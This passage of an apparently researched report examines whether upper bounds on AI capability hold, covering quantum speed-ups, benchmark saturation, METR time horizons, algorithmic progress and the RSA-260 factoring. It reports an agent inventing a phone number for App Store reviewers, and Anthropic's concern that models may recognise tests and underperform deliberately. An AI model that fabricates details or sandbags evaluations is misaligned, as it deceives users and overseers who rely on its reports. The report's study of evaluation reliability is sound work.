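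Their point about hypercomputation is correct but rules out little, because a system could far exceed people without solving any uncomputable problem. Their point about reinforcement learning is more useful, though it is weaker when the environment is a simulation that a computer could speed up. They also write, mistakenly, that the problems quantum computers solve efficiently do not overlap with NP, but a yes-or-no version of factoring belongs to both classes. Their conclusion that quantum technology alone will not produce superintelligence is plausible, but an evaluator needs to know how much the technology would add to an already strong system, which depends on running times.

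### A search example

Suppose an AI system has to find the one correct key among N candidates and can check whether a given key is correct. Assume, for illustration, that its classical machines check 10^12 candidates per second and its quantum computer takes 10 seconds to run one step of Grover's algorithm. The quantum step is slow because error correction slows every gate and each check needs many gates.

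With 2^60 candidates, the classical machines take 13 days to check them all. Grover's algorithm needs about 0.79 × 2^30 steps, or 840 million, which take about 270 years. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the classical time but multiplies the quantum time by only 1.4, so the two times become equal near 2^86 candidates, at about two million years. The quantum computer is faster only for larger searches, which would take too long to finish on either kind of hardware.

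If a quantum step takes time t_Q and a classical check takes t_C, the search times are equal when N × t_C = 0.79 × √N × t_Q. The break-even time is then about

0.62 × t_Q² / t_C.

Because t_Q is squared, faster quantum steps change the result much more than faster classical machines do.

| Change to the example | Break-even size | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^86 | 2 million years |
| Classical machines 1,000 times faster | 2^106 | 2 billion years |
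| Classical machines 1,000 times slower | 2^66 | 2,000 years |
| Quantum steps 1,000 times faster | 2^66 | 2 years |
| Quantum steps a million times faster | 2^46 | 1 minute |
| Fourth-power speed-up instead of quadratic | 2^58 | 2.5 days |

Grover's algorithm is provably optimal for plain search, so a fourth-power speed-up is impossible there, but it may be possible for problems with more structure. If each step were a million times faster, it would take 10 microseconds, the time Hoefler and colleagues allow for a single logical gate. Even then, one quantum computer would take about 4.6 million years to search the 2^128 keys of AES-128.

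*The Fast for the Curious* (2025) explains that the best way to use k quantum computers is to divide the candidates into k groups and search each group on a separate one. This makes the search only √k times faster, while k times as many classical machines make a classical search k times faster. In our example, a million quantum computers would reduce the 270 years to about 98 days, still much longer than the 13 days the original classical machines would take.

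### Estimates for more realistic machines

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) reports similar calculations for a design with superconducting qubits. It estimates that the slowest common gate would take about 170 microseconds, while an ordinary processor completes a clock cycle in a third of a nanosecond. If each check needs only 100 of these gates, a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would beat one processor core only on searches that take it longer than 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores, that threshold rises to about a year. Error correction would probably need thousands of cores anyway, so the owner could use those for the classical search instead.

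Useful checks need more gates. For *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method that makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse solution, the break-even time was 320 days against one core and 880,000 years against enough cores to make the classical method a million times faster. With a fourth-power speed-up, it would have been 4.9 hours.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how many simple logic operations each check could involve if a quantum computer had to break even with a single classical chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit was 68, too few for any useful task. With a cubic speed-up, it was 12.5 million. They expect quadratic speed-ups to remain impractical even if quantum technology improves by several orders of magnitude. But by their own formula, a quantum computer 100 times faster could perform 680,000 operations per check. Their conclusion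 therefore holds for the machine they describe, but it holds for faster machines only if the classical side also uses many more chips.

A later estimate is more favourable because the speed-up is larger. Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, studied random 8-SAT, a logic puzzle with eight variables in each clause. Their quantum method makes good settings of the variables more likely, then amplifies the correct ones with a generalisation of Grover's algorithm. By their formulas, its running time grows like 2^(0.044n) for n variables, compared with 2^(0.176n) for the best classical solver they tested, which is roughly a fourth-power speed-up.

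The quantum method breaks even with a classical solver at 179 variables after 15 hours, using 73.9 million physical qubits. The classical solver runs on 46 processor cores, which use as much energy as the classical computing needed for quantum error correction. With optimistic but plausible improvements in hardware and error correction, the quantum computer would need 8.9 million qubits and would break even with a supercomputer of about 726,000 cores after 2.9 hours.

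The quantum growth rate relies partly on an observed but unproven pattern. The comparison also depends on the choice of classical method. Earlier studies used classical growth rates of 2^(0.42n) and 2^(0.345n). At 179 variables, 2^(0.345n) is about a billion times larger than 2^(0.176n). Another improvement in classical solvers could push the break-even point out of reach again.

### Machine learning

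In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving large systems of linear equations. According to Huang and colleagues, it inspired hundreds of other quantum algorithms, many of them claimed to speed up machine learning exponentially. One of these, by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash, recommended products to customers. In January 2018, *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* said it offered a significant speed-up for a real application, but added that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer could not do the same.

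Ewin Tang tried to prove that a quantum algorithm for making recommendations was exponentially faster than any classical one, but instead found a classical algorithm that is only polynomially slower, published in July 2018 as *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*. The quantum algorithm needs a special memory that can quickly turn a row of customer data into the amplitudes of a quantum state. As *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation* (2019) explains, Tang gave the classical algorithm a comparable advantage, a data structure from which it can pick entries at random, choosing large ones more often.

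A program can measure how similar two rows of numbers are by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the answer is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The program can instead estimate the answer by picking positions at random, each with probability equal to the square of the first row's entry there (36% for the first position and 64% for the second). For each pick, it divides the second row's entry by the first row's, which gives 1.33 or 0.75. The average over many picks approaches 0.96. If the squares in each row add up to 1, 10,000 picks give a typical error of at most 0.01, even if the rows have a trillion entries.

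Researchers call this *dequantization* and soon did it for other machine-learning tasks. The resulting classical algorithms are not always practical. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues found in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) that they can work well on very large tables if a few simple patterns explain most of the data, but real data often do not fit this description. The 2009 algorithm also keeps its exponential advantage on some systems of equations, if the conjecture about quantum computers is true.

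Loading data is a further obstacle. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could read a billion bits per second, one ten-thousandth of the rate of an ordinary chip. Reading a petabyte of training data once would take it about three months, compared with 13 minutes for the chip.

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a quantum computer to use a large classical data set without storing it. The computer reads one random sample at a time, slightly changes the amplitudes of its quantum state, and discards the sample. After enough samples, these changes together approximate a lookup of the whole data set in superposition. The paper proves that a small quantum computer can classify items this way, while a classical machine that sees the same number of samples needs exponentially more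 memory. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about computation.

In simulations with film reviews and single-cell gene activity, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced ten thousand to a million times as many stored numbers. Even the upper limit, 60 million numbers, fits in a phone's memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory takes a comparable time and may be faster in practice. An AI developer with a data centre would therefore gain little unless the data arrived too fast to store.

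Quantum computers can also help a system learn from physical experiments. Huang and colleagues describe proofs that a machine can learn some properties of quantum systems from exponentially fewer experiments if it stores the quantum states and processes them together. Experimenters have demonstrated such advantages with superconducting qubits and light. The advantage could help an AI system that studies quantum materials in a laboratory, but the proofs do not cover writing software or finding security flaws.

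### Advantages that classical computers cannot predict

Huang and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture about quantum computers is true, no efficient classical procedure can predict in general which quantum programs would help a system. Their theorem concerns *Pauli propagation*, a classical method that simulates most random quantum circuits well but fails on others. The task is to decide whether the method's predictions for a given circuit are badly wrong or roughly right on most inputs. A quantum computer can decide this by running the circuit on a few random inputs and comparing the results with the predictions.

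The proof that it is hard for classical computers to tell when Pauli propagation fails takes any quantum program that answers a yes-or-no question and attaches a circuit that scrambles a separate set of qubits. If the answer is yes, the combined circuit first runs the scrambling in reverse, so the two cancel and the first output bit equals the first input bit. If the answer is no, only the scrambling happens and the output bit behaves like a fair coin toss. Pauli propagation discards the terms that describe the scrambling, so it predicts a coin toss in both cases and is wrong exactly when the answer is yes. A classical program that could always tell when Pauli propagation fails could therefore answer every yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently.

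An evaluator with only classical machines has, by the theorem, no general way to test whether quantum hardware would help with a given circuit. However, the theorem covers only one family of classical methods, and it relies on circuits constructed for the proof. It does not show that useful programs are often unpredictable, or that any particular task in the table's last row has a hidden speed-up. Proved limits, such as the one on quantum search, still apply to unpredictable programs.

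The evaluator could also get help from a quantum computer without trusting it. Huang and colleagues describe protocols that let an ordinary computer check any quantum computation by exchanging messages with the machine that runs it, provided that the learning-with-errors problem is hard even for quantum computers. The owner of a quantum computer could use such a protocol to prove what a circuit outputs, and the evaluator could then compare those outputs with the classical predictions. But an owner who wanted to hide an advantage could refuse to take part.

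### Looking for the hardware

Quantum hardware is much easier to detect than a new algorithm. An algorithm may be only a few pages long, and a system could work it out during a test, so inspection can't rule out unknown classical methods. The quantum computers in the 8-SAT estimates have millions of physical qubits, and anyone who builds one has to buy equipment, hire specialists and supply power. If an AI system uses someone else's quantum computer over the internet, testers who control its network connection can log or block the traffic. If they confirm that the system has no access to a quantum computer, they can leave quantum speed-ups out of its capability ceiling.

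Inspectors can also ignore the smallest machines for now. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects broad practical gains, including in chemistry and code-breaking, from machines that can run between a billion and a trillion quantum operations, whereas recent sampling experiments used a few thousand. Monitoring only the larger machines will get harder if the size needed for these gains keeps shrinking, as it did in the published designs for breaking RSA-2048.

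Blocking access to quantum hardware during a test is not enough if the developer used a quantum computer earlier. The method by Zhao and colleagues produces a small classical model that can make predictions without further use of quantum hardware. Huang and colleagues report that classical programs trained on data from quantum experiments can solve problems they could not solve without such data. An evaluator therefore also has to find out which quantum machines the developer used to train the system.

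## Benchmarks of AI systems when methods improve

An AI system on ordinary chips can also become much more capable through better training, better tools or more computation per task. Researchers track these gains with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Developers also treat low scores as upper limits on capability, for example when they argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but these limits rarely hold for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum.

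### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

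In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which human working time stands for difficulty.

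Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that reached about 60 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is an extrapolation. The longest tasks also do little to narrow the interval. If β is 0.6, which roughly fits Opus 4.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon solves 56% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon solves 77%. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). If all 31 took exactly eight hours, the two models would solve about 17 and 24 of them. Chance and a few unusual tasks could account for much of that difference.

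Failures on very easy tasks also affect the estimate. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had solved all of them, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so its predicted success rate stayed higher on long tasks.

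| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes), usually within 10% for others |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The human times are uncertain because METR times few people on each long task and relies on an expert's guess for some tasks. About 80% of these guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they seem, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. All these corrections would lower the central estimate, but a firm upper limit would still require long tasks that the models fail.

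In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. If horizons double every four to seven months, raising the reliable limit from 16 to 32 hours would keep the test useful for only about another four to seven months.

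A model can fail tasks shorter than its time horizon and complete longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also better defined than most paid work, since a program can score them. When people judged the whole result instead, the agents did substantially worse. A 12-hour horizon can therefore overstate how useful a model is in an ordinary job, and it doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do in the best case.

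### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

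In late 2025 Ho and colleagues ranked Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks and estimated that the hardest ones were still well beyond the best models, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results don't show how much more ability a model would need before its score began to rise. The 5% score fairly described the systems of July 2025, but nobody could have used it to predict when models would do well on the test.

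Once a model saturates a developer's tests, the developer needs other evidence to claim a ceiling on its capabilities. Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought the argument had missed the possibility that a model could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher.

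### The same model with more help

A tester can raise a model's score without changing the model, most simply by spending more computing time. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and a program can check each answer. The model would score 5% on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but 50 independent attempts would give it a 92% chance of at least one correct answer. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the gain is largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as finding software flaws or writing machine-checked proofs.

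Tools and scaffolds also affect scores, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows showed. *Frontier Lag* uses published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to illustrate how such differences add up. It starts with Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% with the most reasoning allowed, then moves step by step to weaker set-ups.

| Difference in set-up | Share of the score that remains | Model change in the same step |
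|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Smaller class of model | 88% | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Weaker tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

Multiplied together, these four steps leave about 29% of the original score. The figures exaggerate the effect of the set-up, because each step also replaces the model with an older or different one. They better represent the gap between what a careless tester might measure and what was possible in 2026. Small losses also compound. If each of nine independent settings reduces a system's performance by 5%, the system keeps 63% of its performance, and if each reduces it by 10%, the system keeps 39%. *Frontier Lag* cites a cleaner result from METR, which found in 2024 that on some agent tasks, elicitation affected the results much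 more than the model version did.

Further training can produce larger changes. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Thorough tests of the older models, using every tool then available, would not have revealed this gain.

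### Tests in the real world

In *open-world evaluations*, an agent attempts one long, realistic task, and people study the record of what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that ordinary benchmarks can overstate ability, because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. It also argues that they can understate ability, because an agent may fail for trivial reasons, such as being stopped by a CAPTCHA.

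In the paper's own experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the program, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and seeing the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Writing the app cost only about $25. A benchmark with a limit of $100 per task might therefore have recorded a failure, even though the agent had already done nearly all the work.

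Such tests are expensive and hard to repeat. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since the agent might have failed the next nine times. People who help an agent past an obstacle may contribute more than they realise, and an agent with internet access may copy an existing solution instead of working one out.

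A failed open-world test is better evidence of a ceiling on capability than a failed benchmark item, because the testers have removed the trivial obstacles and can see how the attempt went wrong. If the agent ran out of money, they can give it more. If it misunderstood the problem in five different ways, they have some reason to think that more money would not have helped. But they can do this for only a few tasks, and a model may be much better at others. The paper reports, for example, that agents in one study could handle text tasks ten to a hundred times longer than tasks they could do by looking at a screen.

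### Old models in new papers

Published research lags further behind the best available models. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. It compared the models each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

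The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available included the date of their tests, and the audit's other dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that included a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may also have been done more carefully in other ways.

Readers often cannot correct for the lag. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small, two-year-old model without tools. The audit did not rerun the tests, so it does not show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a current model.

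### Measuring algorithmic progress

To know how quickly a ceiling will go out of date, we need to know how fast methods improve. Single benchmarks cover too narrow a range of ability to show this over several years, so Ho and colleagues joined 38 of them together. If models 1 and 2 took one test, and models 2 and 3 took a harder one, model 2's results connect the two tests and allow a comparison between models 1 and 3. For each model and benchmark they assumed

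score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 points a year.

Some of that gain came from larger training runs. To separate it from better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that

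C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit from extra computation, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

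The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family used | k | Yearly fall in the computation needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Each family has only four models. The combined range runs from no improvement in methods to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Earlier work gave slower rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months (with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

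The same scale can be used to detect sudden speed-ups. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But in simulations with no speed-up, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a speed-up had a 20% chance beforehand and the method always detected one, an alarm would raise the chance only to about 40%. On real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times faster in April 2024, just below the twofold change needed to trigger an alarm.

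### Limits based on training computation

Suppose a rule exempts every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because tests show that such models cannot do some dangerous task. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. The same 10^26 operations then do eight times as much, and a developer can match the original models with only 1.25 × 10^25. The rule would have to lower its limit to that number to exempt the same level of capability. The table shows how much more a fixed amount of computation does at other rates of progress.

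| Computation needed for a fixed result | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| Falls sixfold a year | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Falls fiftyfold a year | 50 | 2,500 | 6.25 million |

All four rates are within the published ranges, so nobody can say with confidence whether a two-year-old limit is off by a factor of three or a thousand.

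A limit on training computation also misses capability that comes from outside a model's own training run. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which is called *distillation*, so the small model's own training computation understates what it can do. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for this reason. Better scaffolds and longer reasoning come after training, so they don't count toward the limit either.

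### The pace at Anthropic

The rate of improvement can change too. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. METR attributed most of it, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

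Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how this could affect a limit on training computation. The best models gained 0.55 points each year, about 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from more computation. If the yearly gain became 1.9 times larger while computation kept growing as before, the gain from methods would have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.80 points. The time it takes better methods to halve the computation needed for a given capability would then fall from eight months to about three, and after two years the same computation would do 256 times as much instead of 8 times. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic uses a different index and its gains may divide differently between methods and computation.

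METR acknowledged weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to polls in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but was not confident of this.

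Outsiders could not see all of the speed-up, because part of it showed up only in models that Anthropic had not released. METR included those models, so its figure was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier. With released models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Outsiders who test only released models will therefore tend to set their upper bounds on capability too low.

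### Unsolved problems as test items

When a model answers every question that people can, testers can turn to questions nobody has answered. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The thezvi newsletter's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

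These results set an unusually strong lower bound on the model's capability, because it could not have memorised a solution that did not exist, although parts of one may have been scattered through the literature. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), so readers do not have to rely on the company's word for those.

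The failures are much harder to interpret. The model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems, or 91%. Some of them may have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, and others may need only a second attempt. The table shows how well the model did on the problems within reach of some method at a similar cost, for different guesses about how many there were.

| Share of the 4,000 problems within reach | Model's success rate on those problems |
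|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 10% | 93% |

The same 372 successes could come from a model that missed most of what was possible or from one that found nearly all of it. Running the model again for longer would help a little, because any new solutions would show that the first run had been too short. If it solved no new problems, testers still could not tell whether it had reached its own limit or the limit of what anyone can do.

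Abram (2026) notes in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that a system with internet access can look up the answer to a solved problem, while testers may have no answer to check against for an unsolved one. Unpublished problems from experts prevent such lookups, but they are costly to produce and reflect the experts' tastes. Abram recommends problems that a program can generate, that are hard to solve but easy to check, and whose difficulty the tester can adjust.

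A program can generate puzzles that are certain to have a solution by first choosing values for true-or-false variables and then writing only clauses that those values satisfy. If a system fails to solve one, the tester knows that the puzzle was not impossible. The tester can also make the puzzles gradually larger to see where the system begins to fail. But a solution may exist that no feasible method can find, and careless construction can leave clues that make a large puzzle easy.

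Unsolved problems also become less reliable as tests once a solution is public, because a later model may have trained on it. Testers can still compare systems fairly by giving them all the same fresh problems on the same day, but they cannot reuse those problems to compare this year's models with next year's.

### How long a ceiling lasts

Important safety claims already depend on AI systems having limited abilities. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined this claim that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far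 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If the safeguards cannot support the claim, it matters a great deal whether the models are as weak as they seem. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. That would make it easier for them to underperform deliberately. The claim was also becoming outdated when the review appeared on 20 October. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training another internal model in August or September, and that a further one was complete or nearly so.

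A ceiling based on failed tests can still be useful if the model failed hundreds of varied tasks despite several scaffolds, generous budgets and testers who tried hard to make it succeed. AI progress has been fairly gradual when averaged over many benchmarks. Even reasoning models only about doubled the pace, whereas the attack on SIKE removed nearly all of its security within weeks. Gradual progress makes it reasonable to add a margin to the ceiling and estimate how long that margin will last.

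Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert 64 hours, and the best model has a 50% horizon of four hours. The horizon would have to double four times to reach 64 hours, which takes 16 months if it doubles every four months. A careful tester would subtract one doubling for measurement error, which is often a factor of two, and another for better elicitation after the test. That leaves two doublings, or eight months. If the pace of progress then doubles, as it did at Anthropic, the margin falls to four months.

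Even this may be too generous for a rare but serious harm. With β at 0.6, METR's curve gives a model with a four-hour horizon a 16% chance of success on a 64-hour task. The shallow slope comes partly from careless failures on easy tasks, so that figure may be wrong, but a horizon well below the length of a dangerous task is not enough to rule out success. Testers need to see the model fail at tasks close to the dangerous one.

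Averages can also hide sudden jumps in a single skill. On one machine-learning task in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6, the next version, succeeded every time. On another task, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. A tester who took Opus 4.5's complete failure as a comfortable margin would have been wrong one version later. Testing easier versions of a dangerous task gives better warning. A model that cannot complete the separate steps even with help probably has further to go than one that completes every step but fails to combine them.

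Frequent retesting is practical, since METR needs about one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests on a new model. Testers could give each ceiling an expiry date based on the margin, and withdraw the ceiling early if someone finds a better scaffold or training method. They would also need access to models before release, because a developer can use an internal model for months while outsiders are still testing the previous one.

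## Inferring a system's methods and power from its answers

Outsiders often have to judge a system by the answers its owner publishes, but even an answer that is certainly correct can reveal little about how anyone found it. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two primes from a list of challenges that RSA Security began in 1991, and nobody had factored it before. Anyone could confirm the claim with one division. Lu explained the method only on 9 September, and until then outsiders had little more than the answer.

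Lu joked that the work had taken only "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed that Lu had picked primes at random and tried dividing by each, apparently without AI. The answer alone was enough to reject random picking, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, and a machine that had tested 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^35. But nobody could tell from the answer whether AI had helped, because the factors are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

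Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, told the magazine that factoring RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation, which was "certainly feasible". Anonymous commenters on Hacker News correctly inferred from a similar figure that Lu had probably used the known method with small improvements and faster hardware.

### How Lu did it

Lu used the number field sieve, the best published factoring method for ordinary computers. Like several older methods, it searches for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, when divided by 1,649, 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. The product 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, and subtracting 80 gives 34. The largest number that divides both 34 and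 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 17 × 97.

For a 260-digit number, the program first chooses polynomials that make useful remainders more common. It then *sieves*, collecting billions of partial results, called relations, like those for 41 and 43. Finally, it uses linear algebra to find a combination of relations that gives squares. According to Root.cz (2026), Lu's run collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the linear algebra used a table with about 656 million rows.

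The run used about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day), of which sieving took 3,813. Lu put the cost at about $414,000 at market prices. The main computation took about two weeks. Cognition's AI coding agents, Devin, helped move open-source factoring software onto graphics processors and tune it. Lu estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work, without any new mathematical attack.

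On 19 September Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the slightly larger RSA-896, whose name gives its length in bits instead of digits. Rzeczpospolita (2026) reports that Claude helped adapt the same open-source software and the run took 10 days on up to 2,048 GPUs. Weis said the work had not significantly sped up the algorithm itself.

The work of the number field sieve on a number n grows roughly like

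exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The last column of the table uses this formula. The figure of 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 comes from Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*.

| Number | Length | Computation used | Time taken | Expected work, with RSA-250 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2,700 core-years | a few months | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 13.4 GPU-years | about two weeks | 2.6 |
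| RSA-896 | 896 bits | about 30 GPU-years | 10 days | 6.7 |

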